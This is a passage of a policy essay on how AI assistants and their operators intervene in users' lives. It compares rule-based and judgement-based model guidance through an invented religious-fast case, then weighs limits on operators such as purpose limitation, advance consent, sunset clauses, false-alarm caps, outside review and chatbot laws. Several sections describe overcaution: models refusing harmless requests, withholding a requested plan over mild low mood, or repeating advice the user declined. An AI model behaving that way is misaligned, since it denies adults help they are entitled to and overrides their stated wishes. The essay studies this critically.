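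Anthropic accepts that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation. It objects that they misfire in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model to follow them anyway may affect its behaviour more widely. Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to do this even when it didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. This is a prediction about training, but it fits the evidence that models taught to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse harmless ones with similar wording.

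Anthropic's example is a rule that requires an intervention, which leads to needless interventions when it misfires. A rule that forbids one, such as "do not repeat advice the user has declined", can instead make the model fail to intervene when it should. The argument that rules teach needless caution therefore applies to rules that require interventions and hardly at all to rules that forbid them.

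The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in their documents. Anthropic prefers firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences or a model's judgement is not reliable enough, which is why it restricts its models' ability to report to outsiders. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters, and that some exist only because earlier models needed them. For example, it once told models to show their working on hard calculations, which newer models do without being told.

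Rules also depend on good examples. OpenAI wants its examples to be close to difficult boundaries, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several principles lead to the same answer. Such examples do little to show a model, or a reader, which principle should take priority when principles conflict.

### A five-day religious fast

An invented case shows where the two approaches differ. A woman tells an assistant that she will fast on water alone for five days before a religious festival and asks for a plan that fits around work and prayer. She then mentions that she has felt low since the winter. When the assistant responds to this, she says she has thought it through, doesn't want advice and would like the rest of the plan.

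One assistant has three fixed rules. It helps adults with legal activities that endanger only themselves, stating any serious risks once. If a user mentions low mood, it mentions support once and carries on. It does not repeat advice that a user has declined unless she describes something on a list of emergencies. The other assistant's developer has told it to care about the user's wellbeing, respect her autonomy and use its judgement. The table gives a plausible reply from a well-trained model of each kind.

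| | Fixed rules | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The plan, with a standard paragraph on who should see a doctor first, when to stop and how to start eating again | A question about her health, medicines and earlier fasts, then a plan with warnings that fit her answer |
| Low mood | One sentence saying that hunger can worsen mood and that a doctor or someone she trusts could help, then more of the plan | A question about whether feeling low is part of why she wants to stop eating, then more of the plan unless the answer is worrying |
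| Advice declined | The rest of the plan, without comment | The rest of the plan, perhaps with a daily reminder to notice how she feels |

On the first request, the difference is small. If the woman is a nurse who has fasted every year for two decades, she doesn't need the standard paragraph, but she can skip it in a few seconds. If she takes insulin, asking about her medicines is much more useful than giving a general warning that she might skim.

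The case for judgement is strongest when she mentions her mood. A wish to stop eating can come from faith, depression or an eating disorder, and a rule triggered by the words "feeling low" doesn't distinguish between them. But an assistant using judgement might treat ordinary winter gloom as a reason to withhold the plan until she has talked to someone.

Neither company's guidance supports withholding the plan on this evidence. According to the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, GPT may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what she might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Anthropic's guidance also favours the user's autonomy when the risk is only to herself. A badly written rule could do more harm here than poor judgement. Under the rule "Pause any plan to restrict food if the user mentions low mood", the model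 would withhold the plan from everyone who mentioned low mood.

Once she has declined advice, the fixed rule works better, because anyone who reads the chat can check whether the assistant repeated itself. The other assistant, instructed to respect her autonomy, could give her the plan and still write "notice how your mood is today" under each of the five days. Each reminder is kind and none clearly breaks the instruction, but the assistant has now repeated the declined advice five times.

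The fixed rule can also fail badly. Suppose that on the fourth day she writes that she no longer sees much reason to start eating again. If the list of emergencies contains only fainting, confusion and stated suicidal intent, the assistant says nothing, when a sensible person would ask what she meant.

Combining judgement with a fixed rule would handle her better than either assistant does. The model would judge whether she had said something new and worrying, and a fixed rule would make it drop the subject if she had not. The assistant in OpenAI's flat-Earth example from 2024 did much the same, giving the facts once and then leaving the user alone. This assumes the system correctly identifies her as an adult. If it classified her as 17, the rules for teenagers would apply, and she could not switch them off by asking.

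### Whether "care" permits growth

Almost anything in a user's life can be a matter of care, including sleep, debts and friendships. A developer that wanted its model to comment on late-night shopping could leave the word "care" in its guidance unchanged and sincerely say that it was helping the model to care better. Rizzo and Whitman saw the same danger in the vague concepts behind nudging.

OpenAI's definition of care is narrower than the everyday meaning, since much of it concerns professional norms and reliable work. An accountant can prepare a client's tax return with great care without commenting on the client's drinking. But the word "circumstances" is broad, and the new version also has a subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

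According to Mowshowitz, that subsection warns the model not to overgeneralise from such context or let it override the details of a request. The model should also work the information in silently or naturally where possible, which is usually polite. But if the woman mentioned her low mood in a chat last spring and now gets a more cautious fasting plan because of it, she has no way to notice the connection or to say that she feels better.

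Defenders of the new Spec can reply that care ranks below faithfulness to human intent, so a model should stop caring in ways the user doesn't want. This ranking does limit the model, because when the woman asks for no more advice, her request overrides any default to offer it. An unranked list of values would settle the matter less clearly.

Still, this limit depends on what "intent" means. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the model to understand what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. A model could reason that the woman wants above all to stay healthy, and conclude that its reminders serve her intent. OpenAI's rule against privately deciding what someone "really" wants should stop the model from withholding the plan, but it is much less clear that the rule stops the reminders, because the model is allowed to raise considerations "when appropriate".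 The priority on intent therefore does more to limit how strongly the model intervenes than to limit which subjects it raises or to set how much evidence it needs before commenting.

The model also takes instructions from developers, who direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries and whose instructions outrank the user's. If the developer of a meditation app tells the model to ask about mood every hour, a model that follows the guidance will ask, and the user may have to leave the app to make it stop.

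A model's guidance, however good, governs only the model and not the company's staff or classifiers. Anthropic's staff reported the woman in Florida to the police, although under the company's constitution Claude is not supposed to make such reports itself. If both companies deleted every mention of care from their models' guidance, their classifiers would still flag the same chats and their reviewers would still apply the same criteria for calling the police.

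## Commitments that could bind the operator

An operator's staff can widen an intervention regardless of the model's guidance, so only a law or the operator's promises about its own future decisions can limit them. Governments, police forces and technology companies have tried most of the obvious promises in other settings, with mixed results.

### A written purpose

An operator can write down what an intervention is for and rule out any other use of the data behind it. This mainly prevents expansion that happens because it is easy, as when a company already has linked accounts or age estimates and looks for more uses for them.

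European data protection law calls this purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider how closely that purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has. The company makes this assessment itself, and a regulator may never review it.

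Suppose an operator records how long people chat in order to time break reminders, and now wants to search the records for signs of depression. The stronger case is against allowing this, because a guess about depression is health data and nobody who wanted break reminders would expect the operator to make one. But the operator could argue that both uses protect wellbeing, and that argument is more convincing if it wrote "user wellbeing" as the purpose at the start. European regulators warned in 2013 that a purpose as vague as "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough.

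Legislators can also change a system's purpose. The EU built Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each asylum claim. It opened in 2003, and in 2013 a new regulation gave police forces access to it for investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

A flat ban on new uses of data may hold better than a test of whether each new use is compatible with the original purpose. German law forbids using lorries' motorway toll records for anything but tolls, even by the police. Detectives looking for a lorry driver who had been shooting at other vehicles for years therefore had to set up their own number-plate readers. They caught him in 2013. The ban protected the records of millions of innocent journeys, but it may have delayed his arrest.

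Under California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, a chatbot operator may use a child's personal information only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, or protect "user safety, security, or service integrity", according to the statute as reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This purpose limit stops an operator from selling the information, but not from searching the same chats for another kind of danger, because "safety" is too broad a purpose to limit a safety measure.

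### Consent given in advance

An operator can also promise to intervene only with people who agreed to it beforehand. Each user then decides, while calm, which of her wishes should count later, and the operator cannot add people on its own. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Users of OpenAI's Trusted Contact agree in advance to have a friend alerted, but they can remove the friend at any time, even in the middle of a crisis. Gamstop, a British scheme through which people bar themselves from online gambling, is stricter. They choose a period of at least six months and cannot cancel it early. The looser rule probably suits an alert better, because a user can come to fear a partner they trusted a few months earlier.

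Some evidence from psychiatry suggests that planning ahead helps. In 2016, Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four trials in which patients set out how they wanted to be treated in a future crisis. These patients were about 23% less likely than others to be hospitalized against their will. However, they usually had a clinician's help with the plan, which a settings menu does not offer.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported a similar wish among people who had lived with suicidal thoughts. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, they wanted to choose a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". But ChatGPT had never told the NPR reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature. It didn't tell a colleague who opened a new account either, and its voice version at first suggested she was thinking of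 another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving figures, and said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, though advance consent is worth least when given at that moment.

An operator could get round a promise of consent by hiding it in the terms of service, or by turning the feature on by default and letting people opt out. It could also apply their consent to subjects they never agreed to. A man who lets the assistant tell his sister about self-harm has not agreed to let it tell her about gambling, so each new subject should require new consent from both of them. Consent is no use for police referrals, because nobody planning an attack will agree to be reported.

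### Sunset clauses and their record

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. This works against Higgs's ratchet because somebody has to make the case for keeping the measure, instead of a manager having to make the case for withdrawing it.

When emergency measures have come up for renewal, the people who wanted to keep them have usually won. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament took only days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews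 them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 40 years.

Some clauses did better. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended on schedule after two years. Congress had to keep deciding whether to renew the two remaining Patriot Act powers. When it renewed them in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, it ended that practice. Both powers lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not agree on another renewal.

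These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so they do not give a renewal rate. But that rate matters more than the expiry date. If each vote renews a measure with probability *r*, the measure lasts 1/(1 − *r*) terms on average. With a 90% chance of renewal, a measure with a one-year term lasts ten years. Halving the term to six months cuts that to five years, while lowering the chance of renewal to 50% instead cuts it to two. The formula assumes that every vote is equally hard to win, but renewal probably gets easier as people become used to a measure.

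An expiring measure seems more likely to be dropped when someone other than its owner has to review it first. Since 1977, Texas has given most of its state agencies expiry dates, and a commission with permanent staff studies each agency before its date. The state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright this way. An operator could copy this arrangement, but could also defeat it by renewing everything in one bundle or launching a near-identical feature under another name. OpenAI's promise to Canada to reassess its thresholds "periodically" is weaker than a sunset clause, because it includes no dates and the thresholds stay in place if nobody reassesses them.

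### A cap on needless interventions

Under a cap on false alarms, an operator may not widen an intervention until its false alarm rate falls below an agreed level. This partly corrects the lopsided feedback that pushes thresholds down, because managers who want to catch more real cases must first reduce false alarms.

Police forces use a rule of this kind for burglar alarms, most of which are false. Under national police policy in Britain, an alarm that causes three false calls within twelve months loses its immediate police response until the owner fixes the problem. Salt Lake City went further in 2000 and required someone to confirm a break-in before officers would come, and police call-outs to alarms fell by about 90%. The drawback is that help comes late if burglars break into a house that has lost its immediate response.

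Apple planned something similar for its photo scanning. Nobody would have looked at an account until it had about 30 matches. Apple calculated that this threshold would keep the yearly chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. It never ran the system, so nobody found out whether the figure was right.

The easiest way for an operator to evade a cap on needless interventions is to choose a denominator that makes the rate look low. In the invented example of a detector for violent plans, the lower threshold flagged only 0.5% of harmless users, yet 99.8% of its flags were wrong. An operator could meet a cap on the first figure while failing any sensible cap on the second. It could also let its own reviewers decide which interventions were needless, and they might be too lenient. The right cap also depends on the type of intervention, because one that suits break reminders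 could lead to deaths if applied to crisis referrals.

### Outside review and the Oversight Board

Outside review is meant to guard against biased decision-makers and successors who ignore their predecessors' limits. The best-known attempt is Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's advice on general policy but doesn't have to follow it.

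The Board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but it reviews very few of them. In 2021 it received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. It therefore influences the company mostly through its advice, much of which Meta has followed, for instance by telling more users which rule they had broken.

The Board has been weakest on large changes of scope. It depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Meta did not carry out the claim-by-claim review of its COVID-19 rules that the Board had recommended. In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules without first referring the change to the Board, which objected in April that Meta had announced it "hastily".

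A panel for an assistant would need different powers. It should be able to block an extension, not just comment on one. It should also draw its own random sample of alerts and referrals instead of waiting for appeals, because people often don't know they have anything to appeal. The chats are private, so the panel would have to read them under strict confidentiality, and even then a few more strangers would be reading them.

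### Laws that set a minimum

Laws could set the limits that companies will not set for themselves, but recent chatbot laws mostly require more intervention. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". It defines them by what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose assistants (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

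California's SB 243 requires operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many were needless. Someone injured by a violation, such as a missing reminder, can sue for at least $1,000, but the law does not treat an unnecessary reminder as a violation.

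After eight months, the legislature replaced the three-hour reminder with Adam's Law. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children must limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. The law still requires "usage reminders" but doesn't state an interval. The repeal of the old reminder appears to take effect on 1 January, which would leave California with no required break reminder for six months.

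The intervention has therefore grown from a message into a lock, much as it did in the hypothetical break reminder. It also covers more people. An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections, so an adult on a service that doesn't check ages could also be cut off after an hour.

This expansion happened in the open, so it was not creep in Koops's sense. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* advertised that the law "goes even further" than SB 243, and the law passed the two houses by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2026) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 but promised to build on SB 243. But SB 243 never required operators to find out whether three-hour reminders helped, so legislators had no operator reports on this to consult when they moved on to time limits.

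Adam's Law restrains operators in some ways. If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the operator must either alert the parents or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports the alert as mandatory. The operator need not alert a parent if that could put the child in serious danger, and if it does alert one, it must tell the child. Independent audits begin by 2029, but the law does not require auditors to count needless alerts or lockouts.

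Neither Californian law requires operators to report users to the police, and nor does Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026 after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a chatbot would have to interrupt any user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else, and direct them to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. Operators would publish safety plans and statistics instead of reporting each incident. A minister would review the law within three years and then every five years, but it would stay in force whatever the reviews found.

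Another Californian bill, AB 1988, would halt the conversation. The April version, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), required a pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the chat would stay frozen until a human moderator had reviewed it, and threats to other people would also count. To a suicidal user, the pause could feel like a therapist walking out of the room.

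Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far this duty covers private chats with an assistant.

Liability can have much the same effect without any such duty. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A company facing those penalties would have good reason to call the police before it had strong evidence. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times makes a similar argument about a Canadian bill, under which fines could reach 3% of global revenue or more. The bill includes a defence for companies that took proper care and a rule against unreasonably limiting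 users' expression, but whether these safeguards are enough will depend on regulations that haven't been written yet.

Companies evade legal minimums mainly through definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get state laws worded to exempt some key products. Under Adam's Law, an operator that bars children must check ages and explain how it does so, but is exempt from most other duties. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated its exemption on this ground.

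### A charter for a break reminder

An operator must do what the law requires, but it can promise to follow a procedure before doing more. The invented charter below contains such a promise for one intervention. Its figures are only examples.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help adults who want it notice that they have been chatting for a long time |
| Trigger | Three hours without a ten-minute pause |
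| People covered | Adults who switch it on. A separate charter for minors lists what the law requires |
| Data | A session timer, and a one-week record of who saw a reminder. No message text, and no other use |
| Strength | One line of text that the user can dismiss |
| Who is told | Nobody |
| Error cap | At most 20% of reminders unwelcome, according to a random sample of 1,000 recipients each quarter. Reminders added by an extension must meet the cap by themselves |
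| Review date | 1 December 2027. The feature then ends unless the outside panel renews it |
| Who may change it | The operator may narrow it at once, with public notice. Only the panel may widen it, 30 days after the operator publishes the old and new wording |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a man chatted with the assistant through several nights before he had a breakdown. The operator proposes two changes. Between midnight and five in the morning, the reminder would appear after 90 minutes, and the system would scan messages for signs of low mood.

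The second change fails immediately because the purpose concerns time and the charter excludes message text. The operator may still propose mood detection as a new measure with its own charter, but it would then have to explain openly why people who asked for a timer should have their messages read.

The late-night reminder fits the purpose and needs only a clock, so the operator tries it out on volunteers. The existing rule produces 10,000 reminders, of which 10% are unwelcome. The change adds 2,000 more, of which 45% are unwelcome, many of them to people who work nights. In total, 1,900 of 12,000 reminders are unwelcome, or about 16%, which is well under the cap. But the added reminders have to meet the cap by themselves, and 45% exceeds it.

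The operator tries again with a separate switch for late-night reminders, which is off by default. Night workers leave it off, and only 12% of the added reminders in a sample of 1,000 are now unwelcome, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 14%. The panel approves the change after the 30 days.

The man in the newspaper might never have touched the switch. The charter counts reminders that people did not want, but not people who needed one and didn't get it. That is probably tolerable for a break reminder. A charter for crisis referrals would also need to count missed cases, and should not let the operator narrow the measure as freely as this one does.

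### New dangers and emergency extensions

The main objection to binding limits is that dangers can appear faster than a panel can act. In 2025, operators had to respond to users whose delusions grew during long conversations, a danger that safeguards built around suicide did not cover well. If a charter had forced OpenAI to wait 30 days before ChatGPT could urge a sleepless user to rest, someone might have been hurt in the meantime.

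A charter could allow emergency extensions that start at once and lapse after, say, 60 days. The operator would publish its reason on the first day and delete any extra data when the extension ended. The record of sunset clauses suggests that a panel would renew most extensions, especially while the case that prompted them was still in the news.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. A simple majority of the legislature could extend them for two or three months, and further renewals would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. On a panel of nine, that means five votes, then six, seven and eight. If the danger is real and the measure helps, the evidence should get stronger over time.

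South Africa's constitution has a milder version: the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly, and every later one needs 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without such a vote, and it lasted more than two years. An operator could do the same by calling its second emergency extension a new feature, so a charter should treat all measures with the same trigger as one measure.

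### Why a company would keep a promise it can revise

An organization that writes its own charter can usually change it. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for duties written into law rather than voluntary commitments.

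A published promise has some legal force while it stands. American companies that break their word to consumers risk a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 after it collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and used them to target advertising. A company cannot always escape by editing the promise, either. In 2004 the Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. But such cases also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

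A company might keep a strict promise because people tell an assistant more when they know what will happen to the information. This only works if they believe the promise, so the company gains by making the promise hard to withdraw. It could give the panel a veto by contract, fund the panel through a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, and promise users enough notice of any change to leave and take their data with them.

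Competition discourages operators from capping their own interventions. The first operator to do so will face the blame alone when it misses a case, and a lawyer for the victim's family may present the cap as proof that the company accepted the risk. A law that applied to every operator would remove that disadvantage. Forlini describes how OpenAI, which had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, helped to shape Adam's Law and then supported it. OpenAI may have supported it partly because a shared standard also binds competitors.

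So far, legislators have used that advantage to set minimums. They could also require every operator to publish a charter for each of its interventions, while letting the operator decide the contents. They could then let users sue an operator that breaches its charter, as SB 243 lets them sue over a missing reminder.
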